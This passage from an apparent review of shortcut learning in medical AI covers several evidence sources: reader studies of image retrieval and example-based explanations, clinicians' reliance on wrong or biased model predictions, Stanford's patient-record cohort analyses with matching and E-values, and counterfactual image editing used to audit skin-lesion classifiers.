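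The program formed the groups without labels for these artefacts. In the skin photographs, it also found groups of internal features that responded to white hair and to a bluish tint, which were not among the artefacts chosen for the tests. This is some evidence that the method can find unexpected patterns. But an expert still has to decide what each group means, since a bluish tint could come from the lighting or from the mole itself. Pahde and colleagues caution that an unusual pattern may be medically valid but rarely used.

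The choice of scores also affects which artefacts form groups. When the program grouped ordinary heat maps, the black circles formed a group because they always appeared in the same place. The rulers formed a group only when the program used scores from inside the network.

A search for outliers may also miss a very common artefact. The planted timestamps and electrical noise did not always appear as outliers, and Pahde and colleagues recommend also examining the model's typical patterns for each diagnosis. The metal marker appears in 74% of the X-rays with pneumonia, so a search for outliers might instead pick out the patients without it.

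Once experts have identified an artefact, the program can search for other images that contain it. As with SMILY's sliders, it first learns a direction in the network's internal space that represents the artefact. It then scores each image by how far its internal activity lies in that direction:

artefact score = h · a(x)

where h is the direction and a(x) is the network's internal activity for image x. Experts check the images with the highest scores, correct the labels and repeat the process. The search found rulers and pacemakers in images that had no label for them. In the two-hospital archive, a search like this could help staff count the metal markers.

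## What clinicians do with retrieved cases

Developers do most of the work of finding shortcuts. Clinicians usually see similar cases in the middle of a diagnosis, with limited time to study them. Researchers test how well this works in reader studies, in which clinicians judge cases with and without a given form of AI support. These studies have measured accuracy, speed, confidence, reliance on the AI and preference, and an improvement in one does not guarantee improvement in another.

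### Image search for lung disease

Most studies of image search concern interstitial lung disease, because its many forms produce overlapping patterns on CT scans and radiologists often need to look them up. In the study by Röhrich and colleagues, eight radiologists each read 27 scans with their usual books and websites. Nine to 15 months later, each read 27 other scans with a search tool also available. Their average reading time fell by 20%, from 279 to 222 seconds, or by 31.3% after adjusting for differences between readers and for whether they looked anything up.

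Practice may explain part of the speedup. The radiologists also became faster on scans for which they looked nothing up, by 39 seconds per scan after adjustment, compared with 110 seconds when they did. They all used the tool in the second round, when they had about a year's more experience and already knew how the study worked.

The effect on accuracy was small. The abstract reports a statistically insignificant rise in overall accuracy from 34.7% to 42.2%, but these figures cover only the scans for which radiologists looked something up.

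| | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Looked something up | 34.7% of 95 readings | 42.2% of 154 readings |
| Looked nothing up | 52.9% of 121 readings | 58.3% of 60 readings |
| All readings | 44.9% of 216 | 46.7% of 214 |

Overall accuracy rose less than accuracy in either group because the groups changed in size. Radiologists looked things up more often when they had the tool, and they were less accurate on the scans where they did so, presumably because those scans were harder. The bottom row gives the fairest comparison, since having the tool affected whether radiologists looked something up. They made 100 correct diagnoses with the tool and 97 without it.

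*Evaluation of a Novel Content-Based Image Retrieval System* (2021), by Pogarell and colleagues, reports much larger gains. Three novices read 50 CT scans without help, then read them again two months later with a search tool. Their accuracy rose from 18% to 84%, 28% to 82%, and 44% to 90%. But the tool also contained a textbook and let readers narrow the list of diseases by clinical details such as smoking status. The study shows that beginners do much better with good reference material, but not how much the similar cases contributed.

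In a small study by Böttcher and colleagues, with three readers and 28 patients, accuracy was 53.6% with image search and 35.7% without it, a difference they describe only as a trend. When readers had to use the tool, the time they spent reading a scan fell from 104 to 54 seconds, but research time rose from 31 to 81 seconds, so the total stayed at 135 seconds.

*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes two other lung studies whose findings also differ on the benefits. In 2022, Choe and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9% with image search. In 2023, Haubold and colleagues found that reading took 22% longer, although the difference shrank to 7% once readers knew the software. Choe's tool had a database with labelled diagnoses, which Röhrich and colleagues say their own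 tool lacked. This may partly explain the larger gain in accuracy in Choe's study, since a similar scan is more useful to a radiologist who knows that patient's diagnosis.

Spada and colleagues summarise another study of usual interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of lung scarring. Nine readers classified 100 CT scans with the help of the three most similar scans and their classifications. Readers at all levels of experience became more accurate and agreed with one another more often.

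Most of these tools use networks that are now several years old, and newer networks would probably find better matches. The studies are better evidence of how radiologists use a search tool than of how well image search performs today.

### Image search for orbital masses

Rumberger and colleagues ran a larger and better balanced study of masses in the eye and its socket. These masses are rare, and 28 of the 36 participating radiologists had little or no experience of reading MRI scans of them. Each radiologist diagnosed eight patients, four with a search tool and four without. Half had the tool for their first four patients and half for their last four, so practice should not favour either condition. All of them could use Google and other reference sources throughout.

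Accuracy was 63.2% without the search tool and 73.6% with it (p = 0.049), while average reading time barely changed (260 and 257 seconds). A specialist who did not know which diagnoses were made with the tool counted a diagnosis as correct if it would have led to the right treatment. This is fairly good evidence that image search can help radiologists with unfamiliar diseases, although the result only just reached statistical significance.

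Rumberger and colleagues give more weight to a different comparison, which groups readings by the sources the radiologists actually used. Accuracy was 55.9% with the usual sources alone, 70.6% with the search tool alone and 83.3% with both. These differences are less reliable because the radiologists chose their sources. When they did not have the search tool, they used no source for 43 of 144 readings and got about 80% of those right, probably because the diagnosis was obvious. That number fell to 11 when they had the tool. The accuracy figures for the search tool therefore probably include some easy scans that the radiologists would otherwise have read without any source.

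With the tool, average accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 scans, stayed the same for 18 and fell for nine. For three of these nine, two out of three radiologists gave the right diagnosis without the tool and none did with it. Only three people read each scan in each condition, so chance alone would produce some reversals. Confusing matches may also have misled the radiologists, a concern that Rumberger and colleagues raise but did not test.

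Radiologists' confidence rose less than their accuracy. They reported sufficient or high confidence in 73.6% of their diagnoses without image search and 77.8% with it. So image search doesn't always make people overconfident, at least when it also makes them more accurate.

### Separating the cases from the AI's answer

All of these search tools gave radiologists diagnostic information along with the similar images. The tool that Röhrich and colleagues tested showed the most likely lung patterns and listed possible diagnoses. The orbital tool ranked diseases by how closely their images resembled the new scan. In the study of usual interstitial pneumonia, readers saw a classification next to each of three similar scans. If all three had the same classification, a reader could adopt it without comparing any images.

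A radiologist who gains accuracy from such a tool may have learned from comparing the images or may have just copied the top diagnosis. Researchers could separate the two by giving another group the same ranked list of diagnoses without the images, but none of these studies did. Solomon and colleagues came closer to this comparison with chest X-rays. Adding four examples to the AI's diagnosis raised physicians' accuracy only slightly.

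*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) also separated the prediction from the explanation. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images of the head in three stages, at least a day apart, with 65 images in each. They saw only the image in the first stage, the image and the estimate of an adapted ProtoPNet model in the second, and both of these with the prototypes behind the model's estimate in the third.

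| What clinicians saw | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 23.5 days | 35% | 3.18 |
| Image and model's estimate | 15.7 days | 70% | 3.33 |
| Image, estimate and prototypes | 14.3 days | 73% | 3.39 |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the estimate. The further gain from the prototypes was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). Six clinicians became more accurate with the prototypes and four less accurate, with individual changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. The ten clinicians improved by 1.4 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The prototypes could modestly improve accuracy, have no effect or slightly reduce it. All participants went through the stages in the same order, so practice could also have contributed to any improvement.

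The model's average error was 9.4 days, so clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates. They had little reason to trust their own judgement on this task, because sonographers normally calculate a fetus's age from measurements rather than estimating it by eye. The prototypes could have helped by leading clinicians to follow the model more often or to notice when it was wrong.

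To measure how far clinicians followed the model, Nicolson and colleagues used the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer's first estimate is 200 days, the model's is 180, and the sonographer's final estimate is 187. The sonographer moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, so the weight of advice is 13/20, or 0.65. A value of 0 means the sonographer ignored the model, and 1 means the sonographer adopted its estimate. The average was 0.65 when sonographers saw only the model's estimate and 0.71 when they also saw the prototypes, which was not a significant change.

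Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when a clinician moved towards a model estimate that was more accurate than the clinician's own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was less accurate. By this definition, clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the prototypes. This difference was not significant either.

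Clinicians' confidence rose significantly when they saw the prototypes, but only by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Their trust did not rise, and average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1, which was close to significance (p = 0.084). Over the whole study, clinicians also became less comfortable with the idea of using such models in their own practice.

The clinicians' comments suggest why they responded so differently. One wrote that seeing which parts of the image the model focused on improved their trust and understanding. Another could not understand why some prototypes came from fetuses of a completely different age. A third lost interest in the model and stopped viewing its predictions, and their average error rose by 4.4 days.

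Clinicians who said the prototypes had helped them tended to have improved. But nothing recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital could not use these characteristics to decide which staff should see prototypes, though it could let staff turn the display off.

### Agreement with wrong predictions

Average accuracy can hide how clinicians respond when the AI is wrong. In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied this with 11 physicians and three medical students. The model classified single heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG) as normal or as one of three abnormal types. For each heartbeat, participants saw the 50 nearest neighbours from the training data, with a chart of their types and an overlay of their traces.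 The search for neighbours used embeddings from the model's last hidden layer.

For comparison, participants also used a display that gave the predicted type and its probability and highlighted the most important parts of the trace. Another version of the neighbour display let them edit the heartbeat, for example by stretching it, and see how the neighbours changed. Each display came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the AI had misclassified.

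| Share of predictions that participants accepted | Highlighted trace | Neighbours | Neighbours and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| AI wrong | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With the highlighted trace, participants accepted about three of the four wrong predictions. Half of the participants started to give the correct answer and then found reasons to agree with the AI. With the neighbours, they accepted about two of the four and were no more reluctant to accept correct predictions. They often wanted more information about the heartbeat or the patient rather than rejecting the wrong predictions outright.

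This is the most encouraging result for similar cases, but it comes from only 14 people, whose responses varied widely. The neighbour display also included a chart of how many of the 50 heartbeats belonged to each type, so participants could see at once that the evidence was divided. That chart, rather than the examples, might have produced much of the caution.

In Solomon's experiment, one-sided examples did not help physicians when the AI was wrong. The ECG display included neighbours of other beat types whenever the search found them. One participant noticed that a beat the model had called normal did not look much like its normal neighbours, and chose the correct abnormal type instead. Examples may protect against errors mainly when they include other diagnoses, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to establish this.

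#### Learning about an AI before using it

Clinicians can also use similar cases to learn when an AI tends to be right. Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, tested this with 16 therapists who assessed how well stroke survivors performed an arm exercise. The therapists could browse the nearest neighbours of a patient's exercise and see how the AI had performed on each and how well human therapists had agreed. In the comparison condition, they saw only the features most important to the AI's assessment.

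The therapists assessed each exercise before and after seeing the AI's output, which was wrong half of the time. When it was wrong, their performance score fell by 11 points without the neighbours (from 79 to 68) and by 7 points with them (from 86 to 79). The neighbours may therefore have reduced over-reliance (following the AI when it is wrong). However, when the AI was right, the therapists' score rose by only 1 point with the neighbours, from 87, compared with 4 points without them, from 84. The therapists may have become less willing to follow the AI in general, although the higher starting score with the neighbours also left less room for improvement.

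The therapists' final decisions were right 89.6% of the time with the neighbours and 88.9% without them, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. Lee and colleagues give the difference as 2.7% in their discussion, which does not match their detailed results. The therapists worked faster with the neighbours, taking 45 seconds per assessment instead of 60.

### What clinicians say they want

Doctors often say they want AI to explain its diagnoses. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of 33 physicians and medical students agreed that this is important. They most liked a box around the abnormality combined with a written report. But participants still trusted half of the false diagnoses across the explanation methods, and even the favourite combination led to false diagnoses 32% of the time. The survey did not test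 similar cases, but it shows that a popular explanation does not necessarily protect people from errors.

Clinicians' views on similar cases are mixed. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, about a model that used admission notes to predict whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. The clinicians compared four explanations: three similar patients, a written rationale from a language model, and two ways of highlighting important words.

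The written rationale was the favourite of 15 participants, and one of the highlighting methods was the favourite of 12. Participants ranked similar patients last for use in real clinical settings. Seven called them helpful for tasks such as planning treatment or supporting a diagnosis, but 14 thought the explanations needed improvement, such as closer matches on the patient's main complaint. Hou and Wang conclude that clinicians strongly preferred similar patients and written rationales, but the participants' rankings support this only for the rationales.

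More participants said that seeing similar patients increased their trust than said the same of either highlighting method. Hou and Wang suggest this is because clinicians rely on past experience. But the program retrieved only patients with the predicted outcome. If the model predicted death, the clinician saw three similar patients who had died, even though only about 10% of the patients in the training data had. Cases chosen this way support the prediction whether it is right or wrong, so greater trust is not necessarily an advantage.

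Therapists were slightly more positive. Before their experiment, Lee and colleagues interviewed ten therapists about explanations based on similar examples, important features, and counterfactuals, which show how a different input would change the AI's answer. For learning about a new AI system, the therapists narrowly preferred similar examples (36.7%) to counterfactuals (35.0%) and features (28.3%). For making decisions, examples and features tied at 33.9%. The interviews suggest that clinicians might value similar cases more when getting to know a system than when treating a patient, though they don't show strong demand for them.

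### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

One large experiment tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model that relies on the wrong information, but it used heat maps rather than retrieved cases. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises the study, for which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from chest X-rays and clinical descriptions. Without AI, the participants were right about 73% of the time.

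A reasonably accurate model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. Deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the loss. The maps for the age-based model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who did not have it.

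Showing similar cases might make this bias easier or harder to spot. If the model relied on age, most of a patient's nearest neighbours would be over 80, and a clinician might notice this if the display gave their ages. But pneumonia is common in old people, so a set of elderly patients with pneumonia could look reasonable. The experiment gives no direct evidence either way, though it does show that clinicians can follow a biased model even when the explanation points to the wrong part of the image.

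### Whether clinicians can detect a spurious correlation

None of these studies asked clinicians to use retrieved cases to detect a spurious correlation. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar test, but with influential training images and photographs of dogs.

The ECG study provides the closest evidence from clinicians, because its data had two known weaknesses. The experts who labelled the heartbeats had seen the beats before and after each one, but the model and the participants saw only a single beat, so some nearly identical heartbeats had different labels. Several participants noticed this kind of problem. One wanted to know why some odd-looking beats counted as normal, and another guessed that the labels were probably correct but relied on information the model did not have.

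The other weakness was that some types of heartbeat were rare. One abnormal type made up only 2.7% of the training data, so the search often could not find 50 good matches for it. Suresh and colleagues report that participants who saw poor matches did not think of rarity as the cause, although they understood once someone explained it. Clinicians can see conflicting labels in the cases on the screen, but rarity and spurious correlations are properties of the whole data set. This suggests that clinicians would often miss a spurious correlation unless the display gave them statistics as well as cases.

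Clinicians can also be too ready to accept what a model seems to have learned. One participant in the ECG study said that ventricular ectopic beats, a type of extra heartbeat, should be broad, and was satisfied to see broad beats among the neighbours. Another, who thought they tend to be narrow, stretched a narrow beat, saw the neighbours shift towards normal as expected, and became more confident in the model. Ventricular ectopic beats are typically broad, so the result had apparently reinforced a mistaken belief. Editing a case is a good way to find out what a model relies on, but the clinician still has to know whether relying on it makes sense.

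Similarly, a clinician looking at fetal ultrasound images noticed that some prototypes lay in a part of the skull full of image artefacts, where the naked eye cannot make anything out, but added that "maybe the algorithm can". The model may well have found a real sign of age there, but it could also have learned a shortcut from the artefacts. Nothing in the display helped the clinician tell which.

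#### Limits of the existing measurements

Higher accuracy in a reader study doesn't show that the retrieved cases are free of shortcuts, because the test patients often come from the same source as the archive. In the orbital study, all the test scans came from a Berlin hospital that also supplied part of the archive, and in the study by Röhrich and colleagues, they all came from a single scanner. A shortcut that works at that hospital or on that scanner could make the tool look more useful.

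The two-hospital example shows how this could happen. Suppose a search tool matches X-rays only by whether they show the metal marker. In the pooled archive, 74% of patients with pneumonia and 42% of those without it have the marker, so ranking patients by the marker alone gives an AUC of 0.66. Clinicians who followed this tool would probably do better than chance on new patients from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital where the marker was unrelated to pneumonia, the AUC would be 0.5, which is no better than chance.

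Counting how often clinicians reject wrong predictions does not show whether they noticed a shortcut either. A model that relies on a shortcut is often right, and a clinician who accepts its correct predictions will score well without noticing the shortcut. A clinician can also reject a wrong prediction because the patient's image looks healthy, without knowing what caused the model's error.

Confidence and trust are even weaker evidence, because a shortcut can make the neighbours agree more closely on the diagnosis.

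A direct test would need models with known shortcuts and similar models without them. Clinicians would look at the retrieved cases and say whether they thought the model relied on something irrelevant and, if so, what. Researchers would have to count false alarms as well as correct detections. If clinicians flagged 14 of 20 models with a shortcut but also 12 of 20 without one, they would have learned very little from the cases. The test should also compare shortcuts that are easy to see, such as a metal marker, with ones that are not, such as a scanner's contrast. Giving only some of the clinicians each patient's hospital and the relevant base rates along with the images would show whether that information helps.

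## Testing a correlation beyond the retrieved cases

A radiologist who notices the metal marker in five similar X-rays has a hypothesis but needs data from far more patients to test it. The test has six steps, each removing a different source of error.

1. **State the feature precisely.** "Any metal marker" and "a round marker near the left shoulder" pick out different patients. A researcher who settles the wording after seeing the outcomes can choose whichever version fits best.
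2. **Measure it in every eligible record.** The program picked the five neighbours for their similarity, which favours some features over others. Counting the marker in all 2,000 X-rays removes that selection.
3. **Match or adjust for confounders.** Comparing patients within each hospital removes the hospital's influence, and researchers can treat other recorded factors in the same way.
4. **Repeat the comparison in held-out patients.** Most chance correlations disappear here.
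5. **Repeat it at other hospitals.** This exposes shortcuts that depend on how the first hospitals collected their data.
6. **Intervene where possible.** Changing the feature while leaving everything else alone shows whether it causes the outcome.

Doctors often have to treat a patient before anyone can complete all six.

### Earlier children with lupus

In *Evidence-Based Medicine in the EMR Era*, Frankovich, Longhurst and Sutherland (2011) describe such a decision at Stanford. They had admitted a 13-year-old girl with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. She was losing a lot of protein in her urine, her pancreas was inflamed, and she had antiphospholipid antibodies, which promote clotting. The doctors feared a blood clot, but drugs that prevent clots can cause dangerous bleeding. They found no study of patients like her, and their colleagues did not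 agree on what to do.

They turned to the electronic records of 98 children with lupus their division had treated between October 2004 and July 2009. The hospital already kept this complete cohort for research, so nobody chose the children for their resemblance to the girl. One doctor searched the records for keywords such as "thrombosis" and "blood clot", read the surrounding sentences, and finished in under four hours. They defined pancreatitis as a lipase level at twice the normal limit together with abdominal pain. To find patients with antiphospholipid antibodies, the doctor searched for "aspirin", which the hospital gave to every patient who had them, and then confirmed the antibodies in the laboratory results.

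Ten of the 98 children had developed a clot while acutely ill. The counts for children without each risk factor follow by subtraction.

| Risk factor | Clots among children with it | Clots among children without it | Published relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protein loss at any time | 8 of 36 (22%) | 2 of 62 (3%) | 7.8 (1.7 to 50) |
| Heavy protein loss for over 60 days | 7 of 23 (30%) | 3 of 75 (4%) | 14.7 (3.3 to 96) |
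| Pancreatitis | 5 of 8 (63%) | 5 of 90 (6%) | 11.8 (3.8 to 27) |
| Antiphospholipid antibodies | 6 of 51 (12%) | 4 of 47 (9%) | 1.0 (0.3 to 3.7) |

The published relative risks do not match these counts. For lasting protein loss, dividing 30% by 4% gives 7.6, about half the published figure. Frankovich and colleagues do not explain how they calculated theirs.

Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the two strongest results. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.001 for lasting protein loss and 0.0002 for pancreatitis, both well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four tests. The doctors also took the risk factors from the girl's condition, so they were not testing a pattern on the same cases that had suggested it.

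Confounding is a much bigger problem, because the article reports no matching or adjustment. Children with pancreatitis or lasting kidney trouble were probably sicker than the others in many ways. *Thrombosis in Chronic Kidney Disease in Children* lists immobility, infection, catheters and intravenous steroids among the factors that promote clots in children with severe protein loss. Doctors may also have scanned the sickest children more often and so found more of their clots. The risk factors also overlapped: seven of the ten children with clots had lasting protein loss and five had pancreatitis, so at least two had both. With only ten clots, no statistical method could have separated all these influences.

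Other evidence supports the correlation between severe protein loss and clots. Such loss carries some of the body's natural anticoagulants out in the urine, which is a plausible mechanism, and *Thrombosis and Anticoagulation Therapy in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* lists nephrotic syndrome, which involves severe protein loss, as a risk factor for clots in arteries. But other evidence contradicts the Stanford records, which showed no extra risk from antiphospholipid antibodies. *Thrombosis in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reviews research in which about 40% of lupus patients with these antibodies had a history of clots, compared with 10% to 18% of those without them. The Stanford cohort may have been too small to detect the difference, since its confidence interval reaches 3.7. The aspirin may also have hidden the difference by preventing clots, much as intensive care hid the danger of asthma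 in the pneumonia data.

The doctors gave the girl an anticoagulant within 24 hours of her admission. She had no clot and no complications from the drug, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because 16 of the 23 earlier children with lasting protein loss had no clot either. Frankovich and colleagues concede that "we may never really know". The cohort gave an estimate of her risk of clotting, but finding out whether the drug would lower that risk by more than it raised the risk of bleeding would have required comparing treated children with untreated ones.

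After the article appeared, the hospital warned Frankovich not to do such analyses again until it had a proper framework for using patients' data, according to a magazine article reposted by Predictive Analytics World.

### The green button and the consultation service

In *A 'green button' for using aggregate patient data* (2014), Longhurst, Robert Harrington and Nigam Shah proposed making such searches routine. A function inside the electronic record would show a doctor how similar patients had fared. They meant it for decisions on which no good trial existed. They also wanted to use it to choose which questions most deserved a randomised trial. Hospitals could then run those trials through the same records.

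From 2017 to August 2019, doctors could email questions to a four-person consultation service at Stanford. Gombar, Callahan and colleagues (2019) argue in *It is time to learn from patients like mine* that fully automatic tools are unsuitable for this work because the records are incomplete and biased, so experts have to define the patients and judge the results. For each question, a clinician on the team first specified the population, the treatment or feature, the comparison group, the outcome and the time frame. A data specialist then searched for the patients in Stanford's records, which covered 3.1 million people, or in one of two insurance databases covering 124 million and 53 million.

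One doctor asked whether patients with slightly raised free light chains, which are antibody fragments in the blood, later develop cancer. The team looked for adults with no history of blood cancer whose first test showed a kappa level of 2.1 to 5.0 or a lambda level of 2.7 to 5.0, with a normal ratio between the two. It found 760 such patients and 1,012 with normal levels. Those with raised levels developed blood cancers sooner (p < 0.001), and the difference remained after matching.

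Even a definition this detailed can introduce bias. Gombar and colleagues write that the comparison group excluded anyone with a history of any cancer, while the group with raised levels excluded only those with a history of blood cancer. If the search followed that wording, some patients with raised levels had a history of another cancer, and chemotherapy for it could have increased their risk of blood cancer. Matching on earlier diagnoses should have corrected some of this bias.

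Another request concerned a patient with melanoma who had a flare-up of herpes after taking nivolumab, one of a group of cancer drugs called PD-1 inhibitors. The team found 587 similar patients, and herpes viruses had flared up no more often in those who took PD-1 inhibitors than in those who took other cancer drugs. Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2021) say in *Using aggregate patient data at the bedside via an on-demand consultation service* that this filled an important gap in the evidence. The result weakens the suspicion that PD-1 inhibitors cause flare-ups, but 587 patients may be too few to rule out a modest increase in an uncommon event.

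The service completed 83 of its first 100 requests, with a median turnaround of five days and an estimated cost of $550 each. Ten of the answers changed patient care and 52 guided further research, so the service produced hypotheses more often than treatment decisions. According to Shah Lab's *Informatics Consultation Service at Stanford*, its founders later started a company, Atropos Health, to offer this kind of service nationally.

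### Matching and the confounding it leaves

Of the 83 completed requests, 35 compared treatments. For these, the team matched patients in two ways and reported both results. The simpler method paired patients who were alike in age, sex, length of record and the year in which they entered the cohort. The other used a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a patient would receive the treatment, given everything in the record beforehand:

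propensity score = P(treatment | earlier diagnoses, procedures and medication)

Two patients with a score of 0.3 may differ in many details, but based on their records, they were equally likely to receive the treatment. If only one received it, comparing their outcomes is fairer than comparing those of treated and untreated patients picked at random.

The same method works for a feature such as the metal marker. If the records include the hospital, every patient at hospital A has a score of 0.9 and every patient at hospital B has a score of 0.1. Matching on the score then pairs patients within a hospital, and the marker's correlation with pneumonia disappears. If the records leave out the hospital and nothing else in them differs between the two sites, every patient has a score of 0.5 and matching leaves the correlation unchanged.

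Callahan and colleagues first tested how well matching worked on eight simulated data sets of 10,000 patients each, some with a confounder and some with a real treatment effect. Their program reached the right answer in all eight, but the only confounder in these data sets was one the program had data on.

They then used Stanford's real records to test drug-outcome pairs that other researchers had classified as unrelated. If chance were the only source of error, about 5% of the pairs should have shown a significant association.

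| Source of the pairs | Pairs tested | False associations | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMOP | 137 | 27 (20%) | 7 |
| EU-ADR | 42 | 7 (17%) | 2 |

The false associations were three to four times as common as expected by chance. Some of the "unrelated" pairs may be related, but the most likely cause of most of the excess is confounders missing from the records. A significant result from one hospital's records therefore warrants less confidence than its p-value implies, even when the records cover thousands of patients.

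Researchers can also ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be. The team's poster, Callahan, Gombar and colleagues (2019), in *Delivering on-demand evidence via an informatics consultation service*, lists a measure of this, the E-value, among its safeguards. For a relative risk RR above 1, it is:

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

In the pooled two-hospital data, pneumonia is 2.8 times as common in patients with the marker (37% against 13%), which gives an E-value of 5.1. A hidden factor could explain the whole correlation if it were 5.1 times as common among patients with the marker and multiplied the risk of pneumonia by 5.1. One of these figures could be lower if the other were higher.

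The hospital meets this condition. Patients with the marker are nine times as likely to come from hospital A (90% versus 10%), and pneumonia is four times as common there. Links of this size can produce a relative risk of up to (9 × 4) / (9 + 4 − 1), or 3.0. Even a researcher who had never thought of the hospital would learn from the E-value that a strong site difference could account for the result.

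Adjustment can also remove a correlation that is worth keeping. Among patients matched on smoking, stained fingers would barely predict lung cancer, but they would still help a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient smokes.

### Repeating the test at other hospitals

The marker would still predict pneumonia in held-out patients from hospitals A and B, so the next step is to test it at a third hospital. Suppose hospital C has 200 patients with the marker and 200 without it, and 20% of each group have pneumonia. The difference is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −8 to 8 percentage points. This excludes the 24-point difference in the pooled data, so the correlation fails this test. With only ten patients in each group, the interval would run from −35 to 35 points, which is too wide to show whether the correlation holds.

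To repeat the test at the new hospital, researchers have to use the original definition of the marker and look for a difference in the original direction. If they try several kinds of marker until one predicts pneumonia, they have started a new search.

Callahan and colleagues reran many of their Stanford comparisons in the two insurance databases. They counted two results as agreeing if both were significant in the same direction or if neither was significant. By this measure, 40 of 59 outcomes (68%) agreed with one database and 39 of 53 (74%) with the other. They consider this comparable to the agreement between randomised trials, which they put at 67% to 87%. Between a quarter and a third of the results did not agree, in some cases probably because one of the databases was too small to detect a real effect.

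Agreement between sites is also weaker evidence when they share a source of bias. If doctors everywhere give one drug to sicker patients, the drug will look harmful in every database. Likewise, if many hospitals use portable X-ray machines for sicker patients, the look of a portable X-ray could predict pneumonia at all of them. The best site for a repeat test is one that collects its data differently, such as a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

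### Intervening on the patient

A randomised experiment removes confounding that nobody has recorded or thought of. If staff at hospital A tossed a coin to decide who wore the metal marker, pneumonia would be equally common in both groups, apart from chance differences. Most medical features, such as pancreatitis in children, cannot be assigned at random. Researchers can instead randomise a treatment that changes the feature, which can show whether the feature matters.

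Lai, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *An informatics consult approach for generating clinical evidence for treatment decisions*, tried to approximate an experiment as closely as possible without running one. They asked whether warfarin, which prevents clots, helps patients who have both an irregular heartbeat and cirrhosis of the liver, and found no trial that had included such patients.

One study selected 1,022 patients who would have qualified for a trial from the records of 3.9 million British adults; 443 of them had started warfarin. It set the rules for eligibility, treatment and follow-up as a trial would, and matched patients on a propensity score that used 22 characteristics. Patients on warfarin died at 0.61 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.76) and had strokes at 0.27 times the rate (0.08 to 0.91). Doctors may have withheld warfarin from patients who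 seemed likely to bleed or already close to death, which would make the drug look better than it is. Matching corrects for this only as far as the 22 characteristics capture the doctors' reasons.

Lai and colleagues therefore added genetic evidence. Warfarin works by blocking vitamin K, and some people inherit gene variants associated with higher levels of it. Inheriting a variant is a little like being randomly assigned to a treatment, because doctors don't choose who gets it. An analysis based on these variants, called Mendelian randomisation, linked higher vitamin K levels to a slightly higher risk of stroke (odds ratio 1.06). But only one of four versions of the analysis found this link, and the data came from the general population, so the evidence supports the drug's mechanism more than its use in people with cirrhosis.

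### Intervening on the model

Developers can run experiments on a model far more easily than doctors can on patients. They add, remove or alter a feature in an image, leave the rest alone and run the model again:

effect of the feature = prediction for the edited image − prediction for the original image

If adding the metal marker raises the predicted probability of pneumonia from 30% to 55%, the model relies on the marker, at least for that X-ray. Averaging the change over many images shows how general the effect is. Editing the image can itself change the prediction, so developers also need a control, such as pasting in an irrelevant patch of the same size.

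Pasting works for a marker, but many features have no clear outline. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a generative model, a network that produces images, to alter photographs of skin (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023). They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless growths that resemble it. Two came from smartphone apps, two came from academic research, and the fifth was a smaller version of a competition winner.

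For each classifier, they trained a network to redraw a photograph so that the classifier would give a chosen answer. Training minimised the sum of three penalties:

total penalty = unrealistic appearance + 3 × failure to recover the original + wrong answer from the classifier

The first penalty keeps the new image looking like a real photograph. The second applies when the network can't turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The third pushes the classifier's output towards the chosen answer. The network made two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. The classifier might have relied on any difference between the two.

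Two dermatologists then examined the pairs, made from 100 photographs taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying device for skin) and 92 taken with ordinary cameras. They did not know which classifier a pair belonged to or which version the classifier had labeled malignant. They first described the differences in their own words, so that a fixed list would not limit what they reported.

The most common difference was how dark the growth was, a feature dermatologists also use. In most pairs one version was darker, and the classifier nearly always called that version malignant. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier, on dermatoscope images, a type it was not trained on. Other differences lay outside the growth, including hair, brown spots, the texture of the surrounding skin and a pink tint over the whole image. The same feature could shift two classifiers' predictions in opposite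 directions.

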